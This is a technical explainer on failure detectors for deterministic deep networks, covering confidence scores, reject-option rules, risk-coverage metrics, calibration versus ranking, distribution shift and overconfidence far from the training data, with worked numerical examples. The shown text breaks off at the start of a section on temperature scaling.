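# Failure detectors for deterministic deep networks: confidence, sensitivity to data and signs of missing evidence

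## What is a failure detector, and why does a deterministic network need one?

A failure detector consists of a function that scores how trustworthy each prediction of a machine-learning model is, and a threshold for that score. When the score falls below the threshold, the system withholds the prediction and passes the case to a person or another system. The models here are deep neural networks, which make predictions through long chains of arithmetic. Training on labelled examples sets the millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, in that arithmetic. Engineers use such networks to read medical images and control vehicles. In *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) listed the lack of reliable uncertainty estimates among the main reasons why safety-critical uses remained rare.

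According to *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026), deployed vision systems accept confident predictions automatically, so a high-confidence error reaches whatever depends on the output.

### From an image to a label

A network that Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained will do as an example. It is a ResNet-18, a standard design with eighteen layers and, in this version, about 11 million weights. It sorts colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes. The layers turn the pixels of an image $x$ into a list of 512 numbers, the penultimate features $\phi(x)$. The last layer then takes ten weighted sums of those features, one per class:

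$$z(x) = W\phi(x) + b$$

These raw class scores are the logits, and they can have any size and either sign. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The class with the largest $p_k$ becomes the label. With three classes and logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox, the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum gives roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the label is "cat". The 0.84 is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the standard baseline confidence score.

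Once training ends, the network's weights are fixed, and the same image gives the same features, logits and label on every run. This is what makes the network deterministic. A weather service can estimate how uncertain a forecast is by running its model fifty times from slightly different starting conditions and measuring how much the results vary. Running a deterministic classifier fifty times on the same photograph can't provide such an estimate, because every run gives the same answer.

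Training itself involves chance, since the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Gawlikowski and colleagues point out that two training runs very rarely end at the same weights. The resulting networks can differ considerably on individual inputs, but a single trained network gives only one of the possible answers for each input. Some methods recover part of the range of answers by training several networks (ensembles) or by switching off random parts of one network at each run (dropout sampling), but they require more computation.

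Softmax probabilities are not enough to detect failures. They come from the same fixed weights as the prediction, so if the network's features place a dog among the cats, the probabilities will also favour "cat". The probability assigned to the predicted class also tends to be too high.

### The option to abstain

A failure is a wrong label from a classifier or, when a network outputs a number such as a distance or a dose, an error too large for the intended use. The detector computes a confidence score $s(x)$, and the system releases the network's prediction only if $s(x) \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold. Otherwise it abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs for which the system releases a prediction, and selective risk is the error rate among those predictions. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if failures tend to get lower scores, also lowers selective risk.

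Gogulapati's network mislabelled 708 of 10,000 test images, or 7.08%. When the system used a score based on the entropy of the softmax probabilities (a measure of how evenly they spread over the classes) and a threshold chosen on separate data, it answered on 84.82% of the images and got 2.05% of those wrong. It withheld its predictions for the other 1,518 images. By subtraction, about 534 of those predictions were wrong, so lowering the error rate also meant withholding about 980 correct ones.

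The idea is much older than deep learning. In the 1950s C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked on machines that read printed characters in business documents, and treated refusing to read a character as a decision with its own penalty. Chow's 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gives the best rejection rule and the resulting tradeoff between errors and rejections. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) trace both abstaining models and systems that switch between models back to this work.

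Chow's rule follows from assigning a loss of 1 to an error and $c$ to an abstention, with $c$ between 0 and 1. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that the predicted label is wrong, given the input $x$. Answering then has an expected loss of $r(x)$ and abstaining has a loss of $c$, so the system should abstain whenever $r(x) > c$. If $c = 0.2$, it should abstain when the predicted label has a less than 80% chance of being right. The decision depends only on whether $r(x)$ exceeds $c$, so it is the same whether that chance is 88% or 96%, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates with this same value of $c$.

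Choosing $c$ can be awkward because a missed tumour and an hour of a radiologist's time aren't measured in the same units. A designer can instead fix a tolerable selective risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that all three formulations lead to the same kind of strategy. It uses the best available classifier, orders the inputs by $r(x)$, and accepts those on one side of a cutoff, with ties at the cutoff decided at random if necessary. Only the cutoff differs between formulations. A confidence score therefore doesn't have to be a probability, as long as it orders the inputs correctly and someone can find the right cutoff.

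That proviso matters because Chow's own rule compares $r(x)$ directly with a cost. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against the rule when confidence scores are estimated from data and so are inexact. Suppose an error costs 1, abstaining costs 0.1, and predictions with an MSP near 0.95 are right only 80% of the time. A threshold of 0.9 accepts them all at an average cost of 0.2 each, twice the cost of abstaining. The threshold can be badly wrong even when the ordering is perfect, because ranking (whether right predictions score above wrong ones) and calibration (whether stated confidence agrees with the observed frequency of being right) are separate properties.

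### Ten predictions

As an example of how researchers measure ranking, suppose ten predictions are sorted from most to least confident, and only the seventh and tenth are wrong.

| Predictions accepted | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 0 | 0% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 100% | 2 | 20% |

Accepting six gives 60% coverage and no error. Accepting eight gives 80% coverage with one error in eight. The risk jumps when the seventh prediction comes in and then drifts down as right answers dilute the mistake, so a designer who can tolerate 12% should accept nine, while one who can tolerate only 10% has to stop at six. (Ten cases are far too few for a real decision. A true error rate of 39% would still produce six clean answers in a row about one time in twenty.)

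The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Eight right and two wrong predictions make 16 pairs. The wrong prediction in seventh place has six right ones above it, and the wrong one in tenth place has eight, so the AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

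The AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, averages selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. In the discrete form that Gogulapati uses, it is the mean of the ten risks from accepting one prediction, then two, and so on:

$$\text{AURC} = \tfrac{1}{10}\left(0+0+0+0+0+0+\tfrac{1}{7}+\tfrac{1}{8}+\tfrac{1}{9}+\tfrac{2}{10}\right) \approx 0.058$$

The two measures can penalise the same mistake differently. If the error in seventh place moves to first, accuracy stays at 80% but the AUROC falls to 0.5, no better than chance. The AURC rises to about 0.303, which is worse than the 0.2 that a random order would give on average, because the top-ranked error is in the accepted set at every threshold that accepts any predictions.

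The AURC also depends on how often the classifier errs, so it is a poor way to compare detectors on different networks. Even a perfect ordering of these ten predictions, with both errors at the bottom, would score about 0.031. Shin and Kim therefore subtract the best achievable value and report the excess, here about 0.027. An excess of zero means that no reordering could lower the AURC.

### Noise, missing knowledge and shift

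Predictions fail for different reasons, which are usually divided into two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, a handwritten digit may be so blurred that it could be a 1 or a 7. Training on more blurred digits would not help, because the image no longer contains the information needed to tell the two apart. A well-trained network can at best divide the probability between them.

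Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Suppose a network trained only on cats and dogs receives a picture of a bird. Adding birds to the training set and the list of classes could help, but until then the network will classify the bird as a cat or a dog. Gawlikowski and colleagues explain why the softmax is unlikely to give each class 50%. Softmax only compares the classes with one another, so if the bird's features fit "cat" badly and "dog" even worse, "cat" gets a high probability.

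Ruggieri and Pugnana pair each kind with a form of abstention. Ambiguity rejection withholds predictions on inputs close to the boundary between classes, and novelty rejection does so on inputs far from the training data, such as a patient younger than any in the training records. A score that works well for ambiguity rejection can be useless for novelty rejection, and vice versa.

Some cases fit both sides of this division. Gawlikowski and colleagues classify a blurred picture of a dog as shifted data rather than noise, but either classification is reasonable. If the training set contained many blurred images, the blur adds uncertainty only through the information it removes. If every training image was sharp, the blur also adds uncertainty that training on blurred images would reduce. Missing measurements are similarly hard to classify. Achanta and Tagasovska (2021), in *Uncertainty Surrogates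 for Deep Learning*, treat unobserved variables as a source of epistemic uncertainty because someone could measure them. But if a network's set of input variables is fixed, more examples of the same kind won't supply the missing variable, so the uncertainty behaves like noise.

Distribution shift is any difference between the data in use and the data used for training. Gawlikowski and colleagues grade inputs by how far they have moved. In-domain inputs come from the same source as the training data, domain-shifted inputs are altered versions of familiar things, and out-of-domain inputs (more often called out-of-distribution, or OOD) belong to a kind absent from training, like the bird. Statisticians also sort shifts by what has changed:

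- Under covariate shift the mix of inputs changes while the right label for each input stays put, as when a camera moves to a darker room.
- Under label shift the classes change in frequency, as in an epidemic.
- Under concept shift the right label for the same input changes, for instance when a company redefines what counts as spam.

A detector that computes its score from the input and fixed weights cannot detect concept shift. It gives an input the same score after the labels are redefined as before, however many predictions have become wrong, so detecting the change requires fresh labels.

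### A probability that nobody can observe

Chow's rule requires $r(x)$, the probability of error on a particular input $x$, which no one can measure. The true label for one case shows only whether the prediction was right or wrong. Estimating an error rate of 10% would take many cases with the same $x$, but a photograph with exactly the same pixels does not recur.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) discusses the difficulty of predicting probabilities for individual people, such as the chance that a patient survives five years after a cancer diagnosis. If the model receives only the patient's age and the shape of the tumour, patients fall into types, and we can count the survivors within each type. If the inputs include a whole genome, each patient is the only one of their type, so there is no group to count within. Even if nature assigns each patient a probability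 and draws the outcome from it, we cannot tell from observed outcomes whether those probabilities are fractions or are all exactly 0 or 1.

This applies to photographs too. If a sharp picture of a cat has one correct label, a deterministic network will either always get it right or always get it wrong. An error probability like 10% describes a group of pictures that someone has chosen to treat as alike, such as all those with an MSP near 0.9, rather than any single picture. The "probability of error" given to a picture therefore depends on which group it is put in.

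Two methods partly get around this. For *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built simulated worlds and set the rules that generate the outcomes, so they can calculate the exact probability for every case. One invented company, described in a short memo, has a 12.3% chance of defaulting on its debt within a year, so the prediction "no default" has exactly that chance of being wrong. Real data come without such rules, but for some image collections, including CIFAR-10H, researchers have gathered labels from many people per image. The share of people who choose each class gives an estimate of its probability. The number of annotators limits the precision of this estimate. If 45 of 50 people call an image a cat, the standard error on that 90% is about four percentage points. Dai and colleagues note that the estimate can also depend on how the annotators were instructed. A deployed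 system doesn't have these labels for new images.

A detector can measure a surrogate of uncertainty, a quantity that tends to vary with the probability of error. Examples include the MSP and the distance between an input's features and those of training examples. Achanta and Tagasovska use "surrogate" more narrowly, for penultimate features that they train to reproduce a fixed pattern for each class, such as a small picture of a numeral. A poor match with the predicted class's pattern then signals doubt. Every such score depends on an assumption about which inputs fail alike, and only error counts over groups of labelled cases can test that assumption. Even the statistical guarantees that Gogulapati computes for accepted predictions cover an error rate across a population of images and do not apply to any single image.

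## What must a failure detector do, and do the requirements conflict?

A surrogate that works for blurred images may fail for unfamiliar ones, and one that works for both may require retraining the network. Engineers want four things from a failure detector, and they can test each separately:

1. Its confidence scores should be accurate, in both ranking and calibration. Labelled examples kept out of training can test both.
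2. Its scores should respond to noise and variation in the data. The test is to degrade images or labels by known amounts and check that confidence falls.
3. It should give a signal where training evidence is missing. The test is to leave some classes out of training and present them afterwards.
4. It should be easy to attach to any network. The test is a list of the changes that the detector requires.

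Achanta and Tagasovska based their experiments on a table of sources of uncertainty. The table separates the inputs from the targets, which are the labels or values that a network learns to predict.

| | Noise (aleatoric) | Missing knowledge (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | noisy measurements, faulty equipment | unmeasured variables, regions without examples |
| Targets | labels derived from noisy inputs, annotators who disagree | a wrong rule or model for producing labels |

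They write that most methods address only one or two of these four cells. They tested for noise in the inputs by adding random noise to images and erasing patches. For noise in the targets, they flipped 30% of the training labels between digits that look alike, such as 1 and 7, and found that the uncertainty scores rose. For missing evidence, they trained on five of a dataset's ten classes and tested on the other five, and rotated images by up to 180 degrees. A wrong labelling rule is harder to test for, because test labels produced by the same rule contain the same mistakes.

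A detector can pass such tests and still give inaccurate confidence, because confidence should fall only as much as the risk of error rises. If 30% of the training images of a 1 are labelled 7, a well-fitted network gives "1" a probability of about 0.7. Its answer is still right every time when judged against correct labels, so the lower confidence doesn't reflect more failures. Rotation has a similar problem, since an upside-down 8 still reads as an 8 but an upside-down 6 reads as a 9.

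*Retrospective Uncertainties for Deep Models using Vine Copulas* (Tagasovska, Ozdemir and Brando, 2023) lists requirements for a method that can be attached to an existing network. The method should need no special loss function (the quantity training minimizes), no special architecture and only a single network. It should also suit different tasks, scale up, and work on an already trained network. Achanta and Tagasovska's surrogates don't meet all of these requirements. They add a term to the loss function, and the penultimate layer must have as many units as the class pattern has pixels, which is 256 for a 16 by 16 pattern. An existing network would therefore need retraining.

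Retraining also makes detectors harder to compare. Suppose a network makes 5 errors in 100 predictions, and a detector ranks them with an AUROC of 0.8. Retraining the network with a new detector adds five errors, all with the lowest confidence scores, and leaves the old errors ranked as before. The AUROC rises to 0.9 even though the network now makes twice as many errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires a single measure that applies to any detector and includes its effect on the classifier, and recommends the AURC. The AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy, which is a drawback when comparing detectors on unrelated networks but useful here, because the new detector caused the change in accuracy.

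They add two more requirements for a fair test. First, it should include a realistic variety of failures. A classifier that separates apes from bears can mislabel a familiar ape, a kind of ape absent from training, a meerkat or a photograph of a house number, and a test that uses only house numbers reveals little about the other failures. Second, the test should count the classifier's actual mistakes. Much research on out-of-distribution detection instead measures how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar data, whether or not the classifier was right.

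### Calibration without ranking, and ranking without calibration

Accurate confidence requires both calibration and scores that separate right predictions from wrong ones, and a detector can have the first without the second. Suppose a network gets 900 of 1,000 predictions right, and a detector gives every prediction a score of 0.9. The detector is perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the predictions with that score are right. But all the scores tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold either keeps every prediction or rejects them all.

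Now suppose another detector gives 0.6 to every right prediction and 0.5 to every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.55 withholds all 100 errors and none of the right answers. Its calibration is poor, though. To measure the average gap, we group the predictions by score, compare each group's score with the share that is right, and weight the difference by the size of the group:

$$0.9 \times |1 - 0.6| + 0.1 \times |0 - 0.5| = 0.41$$

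Replacing 0.6 with 1 and 0.5 with 0 repairs this second detector. The constant score cannot be repaired this way, since any function of 0.9 is also a constant. More generally, a strictly increasing function $h$ keeps every pair of predictions in the same order, because $s(a) > s(b)$ implies $h(s(a)) > h(s(b))$. The AUROC and the risk at each level of coverage depend only on that order, so neither can change. If a wrong prediction scores 0.95 and a right one 0.8, rescaling may turn these into 0.7 and 0.6, but the wrong prediction still scores higher.

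Some calibration methods work during training and can change how examples rank by confidence. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, tested several of them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of small photographs in ten and a hundred classes. Label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct class slightly below 1, improved calibration. But on CIFAR-10 it lowered the AUROC of a 110-layer network's MSP from 0.901 to 0.814, while accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 93.9%. They attribute this to the method lowering confidence on all examples, including the easy ones, which erases information about which examples are hard.

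Better calibration did not always worsen the ranking that much. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently, cut the same network's calibration gap on CIFAR-100 from 0.150 to 0.057, while the AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.846. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number after training, also left the ranking nearly unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues use a decomposition from statistics to explain how calibration can improve while ranking gets worse. For a suitable measure of error in probabilities, the expected loss splits into three parts:

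$$\text{expected loss} = \text{calibration loss} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{aleatoric loss}$$

Calibration loss measures the mismatch between scores and how often predictions are correct. Grouping loss arises when inputs share a score even though the model is more likely to be right on some than on others, and aleatoric loss comes from noise that no score could remove. A method can lower calibration loss by giving very different inputs the same score, but this raises grouping loss.

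The two imaginary detectors show why total loss can mislead. Here the loss is the squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The constant score has an average loss of 0.09, all of it grouping loss, while the perfectly ranked score has an average loss of 0.169, all of it calibration loss. Choosing by total loss would therefore favor the constant score, even though it can't distinguish wrong predictions from right ones.

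Whether a detector needs calibrated scores depends on how they are used. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* argues that filtering needs only ranking. An engineer can use validation data to pick a cutoff that withholds 20% of cases, or one that leaves at most 5% errors, and the numerical values of the scores don't matter. Calibration is necessary when a person reads the score as a probability, or when the rule for abstaining compares it with a cost.

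*Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) responds to an earlier version of Zhu and colleagues' work, claiming that suitable calibration techniques can improve failure detection in certain tasks. This claim is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' results, which show that better calibration is not evidence of better failure detection. They also report that their own training method improves both. A score equal to the true probability of being right would be perfectly calibrated and would rank predictions as well as any score computed from the input can, although with noisy outcomes some errors would still score above right answers.

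### Missing evidence is not the same as error

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a network's scope as the set of inputs the network labels correctly, and argues that this set need not match the training distribution. Networks trained on the same distribution can have different scopes, so the distribution cannot match all of them.

A 34-layer network classified 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. As the photographs were brightened, its accuracy fell to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. There is no obvious brightness at which the photographs stop belonging to the training distribution. If a designer draws the line just below 2, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images will withhold the network's predictions at factor 2, even though about four in five of them are correct.

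At these accuracies, the network would make about 63 errors on 1,000 original photographs and 196 on 1,000 photographs with a brightness factor of 2. The perfect detector would withhold all the brightened images, stopping 196 of the 259 errors, or 76%. It would also discard 804 correct answers and let through all 63 errors on the originals.

The network's failures on familiar data include mislabelling 127 of its 50,000 training images. Guérin and colleagues note that training examples are the only data that unambiguously belong to the training distribution, so lack of coverage can't explain these errors.

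New classes are the most favourable case for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because a network with no "frog" class can never label a frog correctly. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector by using the known origin of each image, and tested it with two networks and nine combinations of familiar and new classes. In most of these 18 tests, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors. It caught a smaller share of errors when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

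The 7% depends on how many new-class images the test contains, and there may be far fewer in everyday use. If 10 new-class images arrive with every 1,000 familiar ones, and the network misclassifies 63 of the familiar ones, it makes 73 errors in total. A perfect detector of new classes would catch 10 of them, about 14%.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision-based landing, makes the same distinction and treats detecting a particular model's failures as the more direct problem. There is still a reason to withhold predictions where evidence is missing, even if many are correct, because nobody has measured the error rate there and an operator has no grounds for relying on them until someone does. Withholding them is a policy about what evidence is acceptable, and the correct predictions it withholds should be counted separately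 from the errors it catches.

### Ambiguous inputs and novel inputs

Ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection withhold predictions in different places. Consider two equally common classes of inputs that lie along a line. Each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the centres are at −2 and 2. The probability that an input at $x$ belongs to the right-hand class is then

$$P(\text{right-hand class} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4x}}$$

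At $x = 0$ the probability is 0.5, so the two classes are equally likely. At $x = 2$ it is 0.9997. At $x = 8$ it differs from 1 by about one part in 80 trillion, although an input that far out would almost never occur in the training data. The confident answer there is right if the bell curves still hold and wrong if the input comes from a third class, but the probability is the same in both cases.

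Zhu and colleagues give the best rule for each kind of rejection. For errors on familiar classes, it is Chow's rule. To exclude unfamiliar inputs, the best rule compares how common an input is among familiar data and among unfamiliar data:

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{in})}{p(x \mid \text{out})} > \frac{1 - \pi}{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the proportion of inputs in use that are familiar. In the example, Chow's rule rejects inputs near 0 and accepts those at 8. The other rule rejects inputs at 8 if unfamiliar inputs are more spread out than familiar ones. It may also reject some inputs near 0, because few training examples fall between the two centres. This overlap helps explain why the MSP is a reasonable baseline for both purposes.

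Scores built for detecting unfamiliar inputs often do poorly at ranking errors. On CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues' 110-layer network had an AUROC of 0.849 with the MSP and 0.768 with the energy score, which is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. A high energy score means at least one class fits well. With two classes, logits of 10 and 10 give a score of about 10.7, and logits of 5 and 0 give about 5.0. The energy score therefore ranks the first input as safer, even though the network gives its two classes equal probability and the second input has an MSP of 0.993.

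The two kinds of input also call for different actions. Suppose a clinic's system withholds its diagnosis for two photographs of skin. One shows a mole that looks halfway between harmless and dangerous. More photographs of similar moles won't show whether this one is dangerous, but a specialist can order a biopsy. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe learning-to-defer methods, which choose between the model and a human expert. The expert may have information the model lacks, such as further test results, but has limited time.

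The other photograph shows an ordinary mole but comes from a new type of camera. A specialist can diagnose this patient too, but if the clinic keeps using the camera, the problem will recur with every patient until someone collects and labels images from that camera and retrains the network. If the network's confidence were 0.6 for both photographs, the system would withhold both diagnoses, but the clinic couldn't tell from the scores which photograph called for new training data.

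Two separate scores help only if they measure different things. Jaeger and colleagues compared a score usually associated with noise in the data with one associated with missing knowledge (an "epistemic" score). As expected, the noise score did better on ordinary test images, but the epistemic score did not do better on shifted data. Calling a score "epistemic" is therefore not enough reason to use it to decide which data to collect.

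### When one number is enough

A system that only has to answer or abstain makes a yes-or-no decision, and a threshold on one number can express any such decision. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, worked out what that number should be when familiar and unfamiliar inputs arrive together. Their system must accept at least a share $t$ of familiar inputs. Subject to that, it minimizes a weighted sum of the selective risk on familiar inputs, with weight $1 - \alpha$, and the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts, with weight $\alpha$. For $\alpha$ below 1, an optimal rule rejects inputs for which the following score is too high:

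$$u(x) = r(x) + \frac{\alpha t}{1 - \alpha}\, g(x)$$

The first term, $r(x)$, is the probability of error if the input is familiar. The second contains $g(x) = p(x \mid \text{out})/p(x \mid \text{in})$, which is high for inputs more typical of unfamiliar data. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) reaches a similar result, in which an input can be a candidate for rejection if it has either a low class probability or a low density ratio $p(x \mid \text{in})/p(x \mid \text{out})$.

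So the decision needs only one number, but that number is computed from both $r(x)$ and $g(x)$. Let $t = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, which makes the weight on $g(x)$ equal to 0.9. An ambiguous input with $r = 0.4$ and $g = 0.1$ scores $0.4 + 0.09 = 0.49$. An unusual input with $r = 0.04$ and $g = 0.5$ scores $0.04 + 0.45 = 0.49$. The system should treat them alike when deciding whether to answer, although the reasons for doubt are different.

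The combined score also depends on $\alpha$, which reflects how harmful it is to accept unfamiliar inputs. If $\alpha$ rises to 0.8, the ambiguous input scores 0.76 and the unusual one 1.84. If it falls to 0.2, they score about 0.42 and 0.15, which reverses their order. Keeping $r$ and $g$, rather than only the combined score, lets an operator recompute the score for a new use and look up why the system abstained.

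The need for $g(x)$ conflicts more seriously with easy attachment. The easiest detector to attach would need only the trained network and familiar data. Franc and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the distributions, no method can guarantee a nearly optimal rule from familiar data alone. For example, two hospitals could have identical training data but different unfamiliar inputs, with X-rays of children at one and X-rays of animals at the other. A learning method that receives only the training data has no basis for choosing different rules for the two hospitals, even if the best rules differ.

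Franc and colleagues avoid this problem by also using an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which an operator can record while the network is in use. This doesn't require labelling the inputs or changing the classifier, but the operator has to wait for the inputs to arrive, and the recorded mixture has to resemble later inputs.

Their theorem covers every possible kind of unfamiliar input, so it doesn't rule out methods that work on particular shifts. Shin and Kim combined the MSP with a measure of how typical an image's features are of its predicted class, and set every parameter using familiar data. The combined score matched or beat the MSP on excess AURC in 382 of 385 tests across five networks. These tests involved separating right from wrong labels on shifted images, which is easier to prepare for than detecting inputs from an unknown class.

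## How much does the network's own output reveal?

Computing a score from the logits requires no change to the network and almost no extra computation, because the network already calculates the logits to choose its label. Engineers usually use the maximum softmax probability (MSP), but other scores can be computed from the same logits, and the choice of score can change which of two predictions is rated safer.

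### Five scores from the same logits

Sort the logits of a network with $K$ classes so that $z_1$ is the largest and $z_2$ the runner-up, and let $p_1, p_2, \dots$ be the matching softmax probabilities. Five common confidence scores are then:

- maximum softmax probability: $p_1$
- negative entropy: $\sum_k p_k \log p_k$
- logit margin: $z_1 - z_2$
- maximum logit: $z_1$
- energy: $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$

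The maximum softmax probability (MSP) ignores how the other classes share the remaining probability. Entropy keeps that information but doesn't single out the predicted class. The logit margin is the gap between the top two logits, so it ignores all the other classes. Suppose one input has probabilities of 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, and another has 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Both have an MSP of 0.6. The first looks safer by entropy, which is lower (0.72 against 0.95), but riskier by logit margin, which is smaller (0.43 against 1.10).

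If these probabilities were exact, each label would be wrong 40% of the time, so the MSP should rank them equally. Cattelan and Silva (2023) point out in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that another score can rank errors better than the MSP only when the softmax probabilities are wrong.

The MSP, entropy and margin also ignore the overall level of the logits. Adding 3 to every logit changes none of them, but it raises the maximum logit and the energy by 3. The scores are linked by

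$$\log p_1 = z_1 - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

so the logarithm of the MSP is the maximum logit minus the energy. The maximum logit discards the competition: logits of (5, 4.9, 0) and (5, 0, 0) get the same score. Energy discards how the classes divide the total. The level that both scores keep may show how well an input fits any class at all, but standard training doesn't control it directly, because the loss depends only on the softmax probabilities.

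Cattelan and Silva compared such scores on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They rescaled the AURC so that 0 means a perfect ordering and 1 means a random one. The classifiers included VGG16 and the newer, more accurate EfficientNet-V2-XL.

| Score | VGG16 | EfficientNet-V2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.184 | 0.440 |
| Negative entropy | 0.197 | 0.597 |
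| Logit margin | 0.205 | 0.194 |
| Maximum logit | 0.338 | 0.768 |

The MSP ranked errors best on VGG16, but on the more accurate network it did much worse than the margin. Training methods explain much of this difference.

### Why confidence rises above accuracy

Classifiers usually learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class $y$. The loss reaches zero only at $p_y = 1$, so training can keep lowering it after the network classifies every training example correctly. Suppose a training image has logits of (4, 2, 0) and the first class is correct. Then $p_y$ is 0.87 and the loss is 0.14. Doubling the last layer's weights and constants gives logits of (8, 4, 0). The predicted label stays the same, but $p_y$ rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02.

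If the second class were the correct one, the same doubling would raise the loss from 2.1 to 4.0. Errors on training images therefore keep the logits from growing, but a large network makes almost none, so its logits grow. It makes more errors on new images, and the inflated logits give those wrong predictions high confidence.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) reported that newer networks were worse calibrated than older ones. On CIFAR-100, a small five-layer network had a calibration gap (also called calibration error) of 4.9%, while a 110-layer network had one of 16.5%. To explain the difference, they followed a 110-layer network through training. In the late stages, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its cross-entropy on those images rose, so its classifications became more accurate as its probabilities got worse. Calibration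 was also worse in deeper and wider networks and in those trained with weaker penalties on large weights, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causes.

Deep networks are no longer generally overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six kinds of image classifier on ImageNet and found that the three most recent designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were less confident than their accuracy warranted. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the Vision Transformer, an older design (86.2% against 81.8%), but had a larger calibration error (0.094 against 0.038).

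### Arbitrarily high confidence far from the data

Even a network whose confidence is about right on familiar images can be almost certain about inputs unlike any it has seen. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

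For any given input, some units are on and the rest output zero. As long as none of them switches, each layer only takes weighted sums and adds constants, so the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

$$z(x) = Vx + a$$

The on-off patterns divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$. Every region is convex, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

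Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, which moves it outwards along a straight line. By convexity, the line cannot leave a region and later return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on,

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls away from the others at a constant rate, so the MSP approaches 1. If two classes have slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 and no constants, the MSP is 0.88 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 50$.

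The proof covers almost every direction, as long as no region's $V$ has two identical rows, which would let two classes tie indefinitely. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

They conclude that techniques working on the classifier's output cannot identify these inputs. This is true of the entropy, which falls to zero, and of the logit margin, which grows without limit, but not always of the maximum logit and the energy. If the slopes are −1 and −3, the MSP still approaches 1, but the maximum logit and the energy score keep falling and would eventually trigger an abstention. If the largest slope is positive, both scores keep rising, so neither guarantees detection.

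Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until each network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range. After the researchers moved them back into range, confidence was still above 95% for at least 98.7% of them on each of four networks.

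The problem was milder on more ordinary inputs. The CIFAR-10 network's average MSP was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on smoothed noise. The MSP still helped distinguish the house numbers from the test images, with an AUROC of 0.85.

Hein and colleagues reduced the problem by adding noise images to the training, searching near each one for the input that made the network most confident, and penalising that confidence. The CIFAR-10 network's average MSP fell to 0.10 on noise, the lowest value possible with ten classes, and to 0.26 on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy. It stayed at 0.76 on photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training images. Scaling up the noise, by a median factor of 45.3, could still produce 99.9% confidence. A detector that measures distance from the training examples avoids this dependence on the softmax.

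### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues' remedy for overconfidence on familiar data was to divide every logit by one number, the temperature $T$, before applying the softmax:

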